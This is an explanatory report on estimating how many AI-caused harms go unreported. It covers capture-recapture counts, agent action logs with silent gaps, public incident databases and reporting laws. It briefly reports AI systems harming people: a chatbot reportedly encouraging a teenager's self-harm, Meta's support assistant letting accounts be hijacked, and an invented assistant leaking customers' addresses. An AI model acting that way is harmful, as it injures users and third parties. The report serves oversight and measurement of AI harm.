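Suppose it finds 5,000 such objections in the invented company's first month. If it finds 5,000 again in the second month but complaints fall from 100 to 60, customers are probably as unhappy as before, and fewer of their complaints are being counted. If objections also fall, to 3,000, either the assistant improved or it became more convincing, and the logs can't show which.

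Reading logs also means reading what people wrote in private. A company may have promised not to do this, or may delete conversations after a few weeks. If the sample includes only customers who agree to have their conversations studied, it may not represent the rest.

### When the users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained, correctly, that the answers had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the three separate faults responsible: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

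To find problems without relying on complaints, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to a small group of users first. But Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so scores on a test that checks only the final result can stay level while users see the model make mistakes along the way.

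The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic began to investigate only when complaints became more frequent and persistent in late August. Its privacy rules then slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers could therefore examine a problem more easily when a user had reported it. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had found the causes and deployed fixes by 12 September.

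The evaluations that failed used sets of test tasks rather than random samples of real conversations, so the episode doesn't prove that a prevalence sample would have missed the faults. But it might have, because graders find only what they are told to look for. Someone checking for dangerous content would have passed a safe but badly written answer. In the invented case, graders who check only refund answers would overlook an assistant that had started to reveal other customers' addresses. The people whose addresses it revealed might well complain, because customers can report any problem they notice.

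## Can overlapping records reveal incidents that nobody recorded?

Customers and reviewers find different problems, and both groups miss some. A company can estimate how many problems both missed by checking how often they found the same one. Biologists developed this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then see what share of a second catch is already marked.

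### From two lists to a total

Suppose the company in the invented case searches the first month's conversation logs with software, and staff confirm 400 harmful conversations without looking at the complaints. When they compare the two lists, 20 of the 100 complaints concern conversations that the log search also found. The company can then reason in three steps:

1. Customers complained about 20 of the 400 harmful conversations in the log list, or 5%.
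2. If those 400 are typical, customers complained about 5% of all harmful conversations.
3. The 100 complaints are therefore 5% of the total, which must be 100 / 0.05 = 2,000.

As a formula:

**estimated total = complaints × log finds ÷ conversations on both lists**

The two lists together contain 480 different conversations, so about 1,520 harmful ones are on neither.

In the second month, complaints fall to 60. The table shows three results that the company might get when it repeats the log search.

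| Invented month | Complaints | Log finds | On both lists | Log finds with a complaint | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 400 | 20 | 5% | 2,000 |
| Second month, fewer harms reported | 60 | 400 | 12 | 3% | 2,000 |
| Second month, less harm | 60 | 240 | 12 | 5% | 1,200 |
| Second month, fewer harms reported and a worse log search | 60 | 240 | 7 | 3% | about 2,000 |

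The company shouldn't rely on the number of log finds alone, because the log search can also get worse. In the last row, this cuts the finds from 400 to 240, which would look like a drop in harm. The overlap reveals the worse search, since only about 7 complaints would match instead of 12.

The difference between 7 and 12 matches is small. If the expected number of matches is 7, the company will still get 12 or more about one time in twenty. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the formula that corrects for small numbers, along with an interval. For the invented first month, that interval runs from about 1,390 to 2,940 harmful events. For the second month, it runs from 1,250 to 3,280 if customers reported fewer harms, and from 760 to 1,970 if harm fell. These ranges overlap so much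 that the company could easily fail to tell the two explanations apart.

The same thing happens with real data. Doerfler and colleagues estimated how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had a recurrence. Hospital reports contained 64 confirmed recurrences, a review of 200 randomly chosen patients found 31, and 12 were on both lists. They estimated 159 recurrences in total, with an interval from 120 to 263.

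The interval would be narrower if the log search found more of the harmful conversations. If the invented company's search found 1,600 of the 2,000, and 80 of those matched a complaint, the interval would shrink to about 1,850 to 2,260. But a company that can already find four fifths of its harmful conversations has little need to estimate how many it missed.

### Which way the estimate errs

The intervals account only for chance. The estimate also depends on four assumptions set out in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*: the lists are independent, every event is equally likely to be captured, records are matched correctly across lists, and nothing enters or leaves the population in between.

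| Assumption | How it could fail at the invented company | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lists | Staff open the log whenever a customer complains | Too low |
| Independent lists | Customers who object in the chat don't bother with the form, and the log search looks for objections | Too high |
| Equal chance of capture | Both lists catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones | Too low |
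| Exact matching | A complaint lacks a conversation number, so staff miss the match | Too high |
| Exact matching | Staff match two different conversations with the same customer | Too low |
| Closed population | Some complaints concern last month's conversations, which are not in this month's logs | Too high |

Lists often depend on each other because one organisation tells another about a case. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* points out that a doctor in Norway who learns that the police and the labour inspectorate are investigating a death may be more likely to record it as work-related. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls such cases "precaptured". These cases inflate the overlap but give no information about how many cases both lists missed.

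The estimate can be badly wrong if even a few cases are added to one list because they were on the other. Suppose harm in the invented case is unchanged and the second month has 60 complaints, 400 log finds and 12 matches, which gives an estimate of 60 × 400 / 12 = 2,000. Staff then look up 18 of the unmatched complaints in the logs and add those conversations to the log list. The list now has 418 entries and 30 matches, so the estimate drops to 60 × 418 / 30 = 836. If staff had not added complaints to the log list in the first month, managers would conclude that harm had fallen by more than half. Jones and colleagues recommend recording how each case entered a list, so that the analyst can remove these referrals. The company could also use a random sample of conversations as its second list, because random selection doesn't depend on whether anyone complained.

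The opposite problem occurs when appearing on one list makes an event less likely to appear on the other. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count a citation graph's links from two lists, one of citations by label and one by name. Authors need only one kind of citation, so the lists overlapped less than independent lists would, which raised the estimate.

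False entries have the same effect, because a harmless conversation in the log list can't match a genuine complaint. If the log list in the invented example contained 100 harmless conversations as well as the 400 harmful ones, the estimate for the first month would be 2,500 instead of 2,000.

Unequal chances of capture may be the hardest problem for an AI deployer to avoid, because an answer that convinces a customer may also convince a reviewer. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 harmful answers are obviously wrong and 1,000 are subtly wrong. Customers complain about 9% of the obvious errors and 1% of the subtle ones, and the log search finds 36% of the obvious errors and 4% of the subtle ones. The company still has 100 complaints and 400 log finds, but about 33 now match, so the estimate is only about 1,200, most of it obvious errors. A new model that made subtler mistakes could therefore appear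 to do less harm.

Matching can be difficult even with good records. In the Dutch hospital study, Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues first matched by patient identity and found that 70 of the 498 harmful events involved a patient who also appeared in a report. When they compared the descriptions, they found that patients or staff had reported only 18 of those 70 events. Matching by identity alone would have put the share of harmful events reported at 14% instead of 3.6%. A company that matches by customer rather than by conversation risks the same error.

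People moving in or out between counts can inflate the estimate, as missed matches can. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns of both, even though it completed its two counts within two days. The invented company can avoid most errors from movement by sorting complaints by the date of the conversation and waiting for late ones.

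### Do more lists help?

With only two lists, an analyst can't test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three. With a third list, the analyst can estimate some of the dependence between the others, but still has to assume something about the cases that no list contains.

That assumption can affect the estimate more than the data do. Jones and colleagues reanalysed records from England in 2009–10 of people who were in drug treatment, on probation or arrested for possession. The three lists included 192,551 users of opiates or crack cocaine. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps perfectly, yet their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Following the usual rule for choosing a model would have led to the highest estimate, which implies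 that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used these drugs. Experts consider that infeasible. Adding a fourth list, of people in prison, raised the estimate to 1.6 million.

Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016), in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease*, tested five methods on simulated outbreaks with a known 5,000 cases. None was accurate in all eight scenarios. In the most complicated one, methods that allowed for referrals came within 20% to 30% of the true number. The model-based methods stayed stable when a source lost up to half its records at random, which is encouraging for a company with a broken form. If the invented form loses complaints regardless of their subject, the number of complaints and the number of matches fall together, and the estimate stays about right.

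### Actions that no log of an AI agent recorded

Some AI systems are *agents*, which carry out tasks by changing files, updating accounts or sending messages. A company audits an agent by reading the logs of its actions, but the software that forwards log records can crash, and a lost record leaves no visible gap. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested whether capture-recapture could estimate how many actions were missing from every log.

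Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions in runs of about two minutes, each with 316 to 353 actions. He had three sources of evidence: an agent-side log of each call the agent made, the receiving server's access log, and the *end state*, which showed the changes and outgoing messages that still existed when the run finished. For 15 to 45 seconds in the middle of each run, he shut down the programs that forwarded the two logs. On average, about 7% of the actions appeared in none of the three sources. A separate ledger recorded every action, so he could check the estimate against the true number.

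The calculation combines the two logs into one list and uses the end state as the other. The two lists miss actions for different reasons. The logs lose actions taken during an outage, while the end state omits actions the agent later overwrote or undid, about two fifths of the total.

In the main test, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. The estimate was typically off by about four actions, while a count of the actions that appeared in at least one source was typically 22 too low.

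Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 under rules he fixed beforehand, mostly because the replay ran late. Counting those 23 as failures gives a success rate of 269 out of 300, which is too low to establish his target of 90%. But the delays mostly coincided with the laptop going to sleep or running on battery, and 20 of the 23 runs left complete records. The interval contained the true number in 19 of those 20, so the exclusions probably didn't inflate the success rate.

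Without the end state, the range estimated from the two logs contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimates were on average 54 actions too low. The same outages had affected both logs, so actions missing from one were often missing from the other. Two logs that fail at different times might give better estimates, but Theodoro did not test that.

This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from only one experimental setup. Many of the runs replayed the same sessions, so they provide less evidence than 277 independent tests would.

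### Failures that the estimate doesn't reveal

In earlier experiments, Theodoro took complete logs of agents' work and deleted records in a simulation. When the logs lost records one at a time and exact identifiers linked the rest, about 95% of the intervals contained the true number, as they should. The table shows what happened when he changed one of these conditions.

| Problem | Intervals that contained the true number |
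|---|---|
| Matching records by what the action did, in office tasks | 89% |
| Matching records by what the action did, in infrastructure tasks | 40% |
| A tool whose individual actions no log listed | 76% |
| Logs losing 12 actions in a row | 56% |
| Logs losing a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not show | 19% |

The unlisted actions came from a tool that let the agent run a script of many operations in a single call. The logs recorded the call but not the operations inside it, and the agent used the tool for 86% of its actions.

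The last problem is the most worrying. The intervals were barely wider than usual, so they would not have alerted anyone to it. Something similar could happen at the invented company if its complaint form failed mainly for Polish speakers and its log search also worked badly in Polish. Both lists would miss the same harm, and the estimate would be too low.

Theodoro concludes that the estimate can be relied on under six conditions:

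1. No counter numbers every action. If there is one, the company can usually read the total from it.
2. An exact identifier links the records of each action.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whichever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. One of the sources is of a different kind from the others, as the end state was.
5. That source is as likely to show the actions that the other logs lost as it is to show the rest.
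6. The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

Someone has to check these conditions by studying how the logs work, because the estimate can look normal even when the conditions don't hold. The successful test met all six, so it doesn't show how much each one matters.

The fourth and fifth conditions would be the hardest for the invented company to meet. Its complaints and flagged outputs may well go through the same database, so one fault could remove both. A routine audit of refund accounts would be a better second source, because it checks what happened to the customer's money instead of the conversation. The audit would have to select accounts without regard to complaints, because otherwise the company would again be counting referrals.

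### What duplicate reports reveal

One list can be enough if several people report the same incident. Liu and colleagues used duplicate reports to estimate how readily residents of different neighbourhoods report problems with street trees. In their model, a tree falls at an unknown time and people report it independently, at some average rate per day, until the city deals with it. If that rate is 0.2 reports a day, the first report arrives after five days on average.

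To estimate the rate, they start the clock at the first report and stop it when the city inspects or repairs the tree, or after 100 days at most:

**reporting rate = later reports ÷ days between the first report and the stop**

They leave out the first report because every incident in the data has one. If they counted it, even a neighbourhood where people hardly ever report anything would appear to report every fallen tree.

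An analyst who knows how long incidents last can also use the rate to estimate how many nobody reported. Suppose a city clears every fallen tree after ten days, whether or not anyone reports it. Residents report 50 trees, and those trees receive 66 further reports over a combined 330 days, or 0.2 a day. The chance that a tree gets no report in ten days is e^(−0.2 × 10), or about 14%. The 50 reported trees are therefore about 86% of the total, so about 58 trees fell, eight of them unreported.

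Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020. After they removed repeat calls and requests the city had not inspected, 81,638 incidents remained. A dangerous tree in poor condition waited an estimated average of 2.2 days for its first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots or pavements, the estimated waits were 111 and 221 days. Neighbourhoods with more graduates, higher incomes and a larger share of white residents tended to report faster.

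The number of incidents reported per tree would have been a poor guide to these differences in reporting speed. Neighbourhoods where residents reported more incidents per tree were, if anything, slightly slower to report each one. The researchers also had 949,352 requests about streets and water in Chicago. Residents there also reported urgent problems faster, and some neighbourhoods were much quicker than others, but the links with some demographic factors differed from those in New York.

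The researchers tested the method on damage from Tropical Storm Isaias. The storm hit New York on 4 August 2020, so they knew roughly when most of the damage had occurred. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the predictions closely followed the actual delays (correlation 0.88). For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is useful for comparing groups but of little use for predicting the delay for any one tree.

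The method also depends on enough incidents being reported more than once. The New York model estimated that about two thirds of incidents could never receive a second report, for example because an inspector had marked the tree or the request was personal.

### When does this work for AI?

The method suits faults that many users encounter independently. Liu and colleagues suggest software bugs as another application. An AI assistant that gives everyone the wrong deadline for holiday returns is a similar case.

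Suppose five such faults in the invented assistant receive 40 further complaints in the first month, counted over a total of 50 days following each fault's first complaint. In the second month, five faults receive 24 further complaints over the same number of days. The rate falls from 0.8 a day to 0.48, the same 40% drop as in all complaints. If as many customers encountered each fault as before, they have become less likely to get a complaint through. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

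Once a complaint reveals the wrong deadline, a company that keeps its logs can get a better estimate by searching for every customer who received that answer. If 800 people received it and 40 complained, the capture rate for that fault is 5%, without assuming anything about how reports arrive over time. The duplicate method is therefore more useful to a regulator or researcher who can see the complaints but not the conversations.

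The method also assumes that users report independently. If one person's post about a fault goes viral, hundreds of others may complain because they read it, and the reporting rate will look too high. A notice on the company's website acknowledging the problem will have the opposite effect.

The method is of little use for private harm, such as a mistake about one customer's account or a dangerous reply to someone in distress, because such harm usually has only one witness. Even a few witnesses may not be enough if they are likely to talk to each other, as Liu and colleagues say of people who might report bed bugs in an apartment. Several complaints from one customer don't count as duplicates. The New York researchers used anonymised caller details to remove such repeats, and a company would have to do the same with its customers' accounts.

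## How much do public AI incident databases miss?

Public databases of AI incidents rely on longer reporting channels than the company in the invented case does, and probably miss many more failures. If these databases also recorded fewer failures of customer-service assistants that month, that would not be enough to show the company's managers that such assistants were improving everywhere.

### Volunteers, an editor and a news feed

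The two best-known public databases collect incidents in very different ways. The AI Incident Database collects links that people submit, mostly to news articles but also to court filings, academic papers and social media posts. An editor decides whether each link describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit stories they happen to read. Some also set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search for news in other languages.

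The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, automated the search for AI incidents in the news. Its monitor uses Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant news.

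The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may count a later article about the same event as a new event. Suppose a newspaper reports on Monday that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm himself. The monitor would add a Wednesday article to the same entry, but an article about the family's lawsuit two months later could start a second entry, and one about the settlement a third. The count therefore depends partly on how long journalists keep covering an event.

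Duplicates also arise within the four days. In early October 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two entries, dated one day apart, about the same fake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor, and three overlapping entries from a single day about hacks of South Korean financial firms. It listed as hazards a speech by SoftBank's chief executive about superintelligence and Apple's plan to warn Mac users about AI agents. If the OECD got better at merging duplicates and removing speeches, its count would fall even if just as many incidents and hazards occurred.

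The AI Incident Database sometimes undercounts events, because its editor may combine closely related ones under one title. Its entries also vary enormously in size, though each adds one to the count. One from July 2026 concerns moderation software that reportedly banned more than 8,000 users of the chat platform Discord by mistake. Another concerns an AI system that skipped or misread graduates' names at a college ceremony in Arizona.

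### Do the rising totals mean more harm?

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database has kept growing since. Daniel Atherton, listed there as lead editor, publishes a summary of new entries every three months. The table shows the number of new entries in each period. The figure for February to April was worked out from the numbering of the entries.

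| Period | New entries in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

The first two figures come from Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025, 2026), and the last from the August 2026 roundup. Later in 2026 the numbering reached at least 1783, an entry in the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers*. The collection held just over 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

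The OECD monitor is about ten times as large. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries there in spring 2026 (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards), and by early October there were about 18,100. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports a peak of 435 incidents in one month at the start of the year. Yet the OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both trends are real, but neither the number of incidents nor their share of the news measures harm.

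The date an entry is added is also a poor guide to when the harm occurred. Of the first 122 entries added between May and July 2026, only 41 are dated within those three months, and 47 are dated 2025 or earlier. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the counts for past years keep changing for this reason. The count for the most recent year will usually be too low at first, as with the latest month of complaints.

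One editor's search can also create a cluster of entries. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local news there and worked backwards through earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred in a country. But the search revealed incidents that the international press had ignored, and there may be many more in countries where nobody has looked.

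### Six places to lose an incident

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a public database. The filters divide the four stages of a company's complaint channel more finely and add the step from a private record to a public one. The table shows how an error by the invented assistant could fail to pass each filter. It starts with 24,000 harmful events in a year, and the share that passes each filter is also invented.

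| Filter | How an error can be lost there | Share that passes | Events left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A customer believes a wrong refund deadline and never applies | 1 in 2 | 12,000 |
| Attribution | A customer blames the company's strict refund rules | 1 in 2 | 6,000 |
| Recording | The company deletes the chat and the customer kept no copy | 1 in 3 | 2,000 |
| Disclosure | The company pays the refund and the customer tells nobody else | 1 in 100 | 20 |
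| Capture | A Polish newspaper runs the story, but no contributor reads it | 1 in 10 | 2 |
| Scope | The article is about bad chatbots in general and describes no particular event | 1 in 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, the database would gain one entry a year from 24,000 harmful events. The true shares are unknown, but the fraction of events recorded can be tiny even if no single filter is extreme.

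Some kinds of harm are also more likely to pass the filters than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to catch sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking person, such as a fatal self-driving car crash or a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a country where few speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Most refund errors are closer to the second case, since each one is small and private.

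### What if a few contributors stop?

The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of people. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions (84%). The rest came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors.

Suppose ten of the 123 contributors supplied half of the named submissions. If those ten stopped submitting, submissions would drop by 42%, about as much as complaints in the invented case. The number of incidents would fall less, because several people often submit articles about the same event. The database would still record famous incidents but miss some that only one contributor would have noticed, so it would be smaller and more biased towards widely read stories.

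One person's absence could greatly affect the editing. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, the database's founder credited Atherton alone as its editing team, while also thanking volunteers and researchers who work with the data (McGregor (2026), *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). If Atherton were ill for two months, new entries might slow down and then jump when he worked through the backlog, much as Tesla's late crash reports did.

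Funding is another weak point. In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) wrote that the database had always run on a tight budget and that its hosting costs had begun to rise. He was looking for companies to sponsor it. Without enough sponsors, the database could record fewer incidents even if AI systems were no safer.

### A check against mandatory crash reports

California provides the best test of how well a news-based database tracks real events. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars there to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

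The database's monthly incident count hardly rose and fell with the number of collisions reported to the state. If the database caught a steady share of collisions, the two would move together. Their correlation was 0.12, which means the number of collisions in a month accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the database's count. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports.

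The average delay of 170 days before news reports appear explains little of the mismatch. When the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the best match, at two months, had a correlation of only 0.20, which could easily be due to chance.

More worryingly, the database had no self-driving incident in 54% of the months compared (57% if the count starts in July 2014), while California received at least one collision report in every month compared. Self-driving cars therefore crashed even in the compared months when the database showed no incidents.

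The database also missed three of the five breaks that the researchers' algorithm found in the state's collision series. These came in early 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing, in late 2021 and in mid-2023. The algorithm found three breaks in the database's series, two of which coincided with the state's.

This comparison is somewhat unfair. Many collisions are minor bumps that no newspaper would cover, so a collection of news stories could miss nearly all of them and still include every death. The database also included incidents from outside California, so the two series did not cover quite the same cars. But the result still counts against using the database's count as a trend, because self-driving cars attract intense press coverage and most other AI systems get far less.

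### Would more sources fill the gaps?

Combining databases finds many more incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the OECD monitor with two hand-edited collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. After removing hazards and duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 6,129 (68%) were only in the OECD monitor.

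The choice of database matters even more for some topics. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents that involved children. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143 of them, AIAAIC 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. A researcher who used only the AI Incident Database would have had less than 4% of the cases. Even in the combined set, the public reports on 112 incidents gave too little detail to identify the kind of harm the child had suffered.

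Some of these children had never used the AI system that harmed them. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. The girls in the photographs were not the app's customers, so its maker might never have heard from them through a complaint form. News reports can reveal this kind of harm when a deployer's own reporting channel misses it.

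Capture-recapture, which would estimate the total number of incidents from the overlap between databases, would probably give far too low a figure, because the databases draw on much of the same news. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) rejects the method for its own collection for a similar reason. The researchers searched 17 types of source for failures of AI agents and found 602 candidates, which left 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates. Because the sources overlap and weren't sampled at random, the duplicates can't show how many failures never became public.

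Their registry also shows how much one source can influence the results. In 336 of the records, a generative AI system acted as an agent, and 81 of these cases (24%) caused real harm. Most of the others were security flaws or demonstrations by researchers. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm. Without that site, the share with real harm rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. If the site's owner stopped publishing, recorded agent failures would drop by more than a fifth. Kumar and colleagues rightly conclude that nobody should use the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

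### Why companies rarely report their own incidents

Companies know the most about their own failures but contribute very little to the public record. Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that could matter to investors, including risks from AI. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these filings with 1,901 incidents involving such companies. The companies had reported 33 of the incidents themselves (1.7%). In half of the cases, they had not mentioned even the general type of risk, either before the incident or in the next filing.

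Disclosure has improved quickly by this looser measure. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, though, companies left out the type of risk in 33% of cases where a system failed or came under attack, and in 98% of cases of wider harm to society, such as disinformation. A company has more reason to warn investors about a crash that could lead to a lawsuit than about harm for which nobody can sue.

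McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent. An honest account of what went wrong helps engineers prevent the next failure, but it also helps the lawyers of people harmed by the last one. Anyone who sues for damages has to show harm, and American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, including incident records that may show it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

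Companies do collect much of the same information under other names, such as user complaints, bug reports and model flaws. McGregor calls these "incident analogues". The invented company's 100 complaints are an example. They may contain everything a public database would record, but the company has no reason to submit them.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from McGregor's experience and conversations, and nobody has tested it. Companies might report just as little without any fear of lawsuits, because reporting takes work and brings them no obvious benefit. American hospitals also face lawsuits, yet the hospital audits showed that they recorded far more harm internally than they reported to anyone outside. Liability may therefore discourage organisations from sharing records more than from keeping them.

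Companies can also benefit from disclosing incidents. McGregor believes that AI products are broadly getting safer and that incident reports are the best way for companies to prove it. Staying silent can also create legal risk, since a company can mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after it has caused harm. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. This suggests that publication can reduce harm, though the mines' disclosure was mandatory.

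Governments have been slow to collect incidents for a related reason. McGregor argues that a public record of harm makes powerful companies easier to sue, so they resist it. Records of security flaws are less controversial, because companies already share them to protect themselves against hackers. He recommends that governments start with AI security incidents and broaden the scope later. This may well be easiest, but it would leave out the invented assistant's errors, which involve no attacker. In his workshop slides, he adds that governments use a great deal of AI, so they have their own interest in knowing how it fails.

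### What the law requires

Laws could make reporting mandatory, as they did for self-driving cars in California. But the new AI laws apply to few companies and mostly keep the reports confidential. The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | When the duty starts | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents, to national authorities | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products | No duty to publish reports |
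| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | August 2025 | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, to the state | January 2026 | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Similar incidents, to the state | January 2027 | No duty to publish reports |

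The EU's rules for high-risk systems have the widest reach, but lawmakers have delayed them past their original start date of August 2026. Until they apply, nobody has to meet their 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that even then, the reports will go to different authorities, and no rule requires anyone to combine them. The definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

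The American state laws are narrower still. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that they cover only a handful of developers. As signed in September 2025, SB 53 gives those developers 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law gives developers 72 hours.

Outsiders can't tell how many reports companies have filed under these laws. The EU's AI Office and California could already have received some, but neither has to publish them individually. California's first summary, due in 2027, will combine and anonymise the incidents, so readers may learn how many were reported without being able to check whether a known incident was among them.

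H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, could eventually lead to a national incident reporting system. McGregor says the bill, as introduced, tries to define competing terms such as "hazard" and "adverse event" and to create a path to federal incident reporting that starts with voluntary steps. He expects a difficult political fight over the definitions and thresholds. Voluntary reporting would not remove the legal worries that he thinks keep companies silent now.

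The company in the invented case probably has no duty under any of these laws. An assistant that answers questions about refunds is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, and a $40 loss is not a serious incident. The company also didn't develop a frontier model, even if it uses one. It could have 2,000 harmful events a month for years without being legally required to file an AI incident report.

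### What a falling count can tell a deployer

A flat or falling count in a public database is almost no evidence of whether a particular AI system has become safer. In the invented case, the filters let through about one incident a year. If harm fell by 40%, the expected number would drop to 0.6, and the chance of a year with no entries would be 55%, compared with 37% if harm had stayed the same. The managers would see an empty year quite often either way.

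The database is even less useful for detecting a broken complaint form. If the form lost two in five complaints, the harm would continue and the number of public incidents would stay about the same. It might rise, because customers who can't get through to the company may complain on social media instead.

Industry-wide counts include more incidents but are still hard to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that the share of coverage fell for some of them. A theme's share can fall simply because another kind of AI incident attracted more attention.

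Rising counts deserve more attention because each genuine entry shows that a certain kind of failure can happen, however many others the database missed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the databases' counts as a rough minimum for most kinds of harm.

The individual entries are more useful to a deployer than the total. An entry from May 2026 describes how Meta's AI support assistant reportedly let people take over well-known Instagram accounts. After reading it, the invented company's managers could check whether someone can get their own assistant to change a customer's login details, even if nobody has complained about that yet.

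## How should a deployer investigate a fall in reports?

The managers in the invented case have 60 complaints where they expected about 100. They should first stop the automatic deletion of chat logs and failed form submissions, since they may need both later. Then they should start with the quick checks, because an hour spent on the counting rules may save weeks of reading conversations.

### Six checks, cheapest first

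The costs in this table are invented.

| Check | Cost | Result that ends the inquiry | Result that sends it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure and counting rules | An hour | Complaints per relevant conversation are level, or the fall disappears when staff recount both months under one rule | Some of the fall remains |
| Change log | An hour | None on its own | Any result, since the log only supplies suspects |
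| Heartbeats and canaries | Two hours | A gap long enough to account for the missing complaints | No gap, or a short one |
| Splitting the data | A day | None on its own | A group where the fall is concentrated, or an even fall |
| Test complaints | A day | Enough go missing to account for the fall | Most or all arrive |
| Random sample of conversations | Weeks | The harm rate clearly fell, or clearly didn't | Too few harmful conversations to tell |

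A check may explain only part of the fall. Suppose the managers find that reviewers rejected 15 complaints in the second month that they would have accepted in the first. Including those complaints raises the second month's total to 75, compared with 100 in the first. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the remaining fall may be due to chance. The next check is still worth doing because it takes only an hour.

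In the invented case, use of the assistant and the rules for counting reports are the same in both months. The change log has two entries for the second month: a correction to the assistant's refund answers on the first day and a new version of the app on the ninth. The log may be incomplete, because a deployer doesn't always know when its supplier changes the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, quotes a practitioner who struggled with "adapting to rapid releases from vendors". The managers should therefore ask the supplier what it changed and when.

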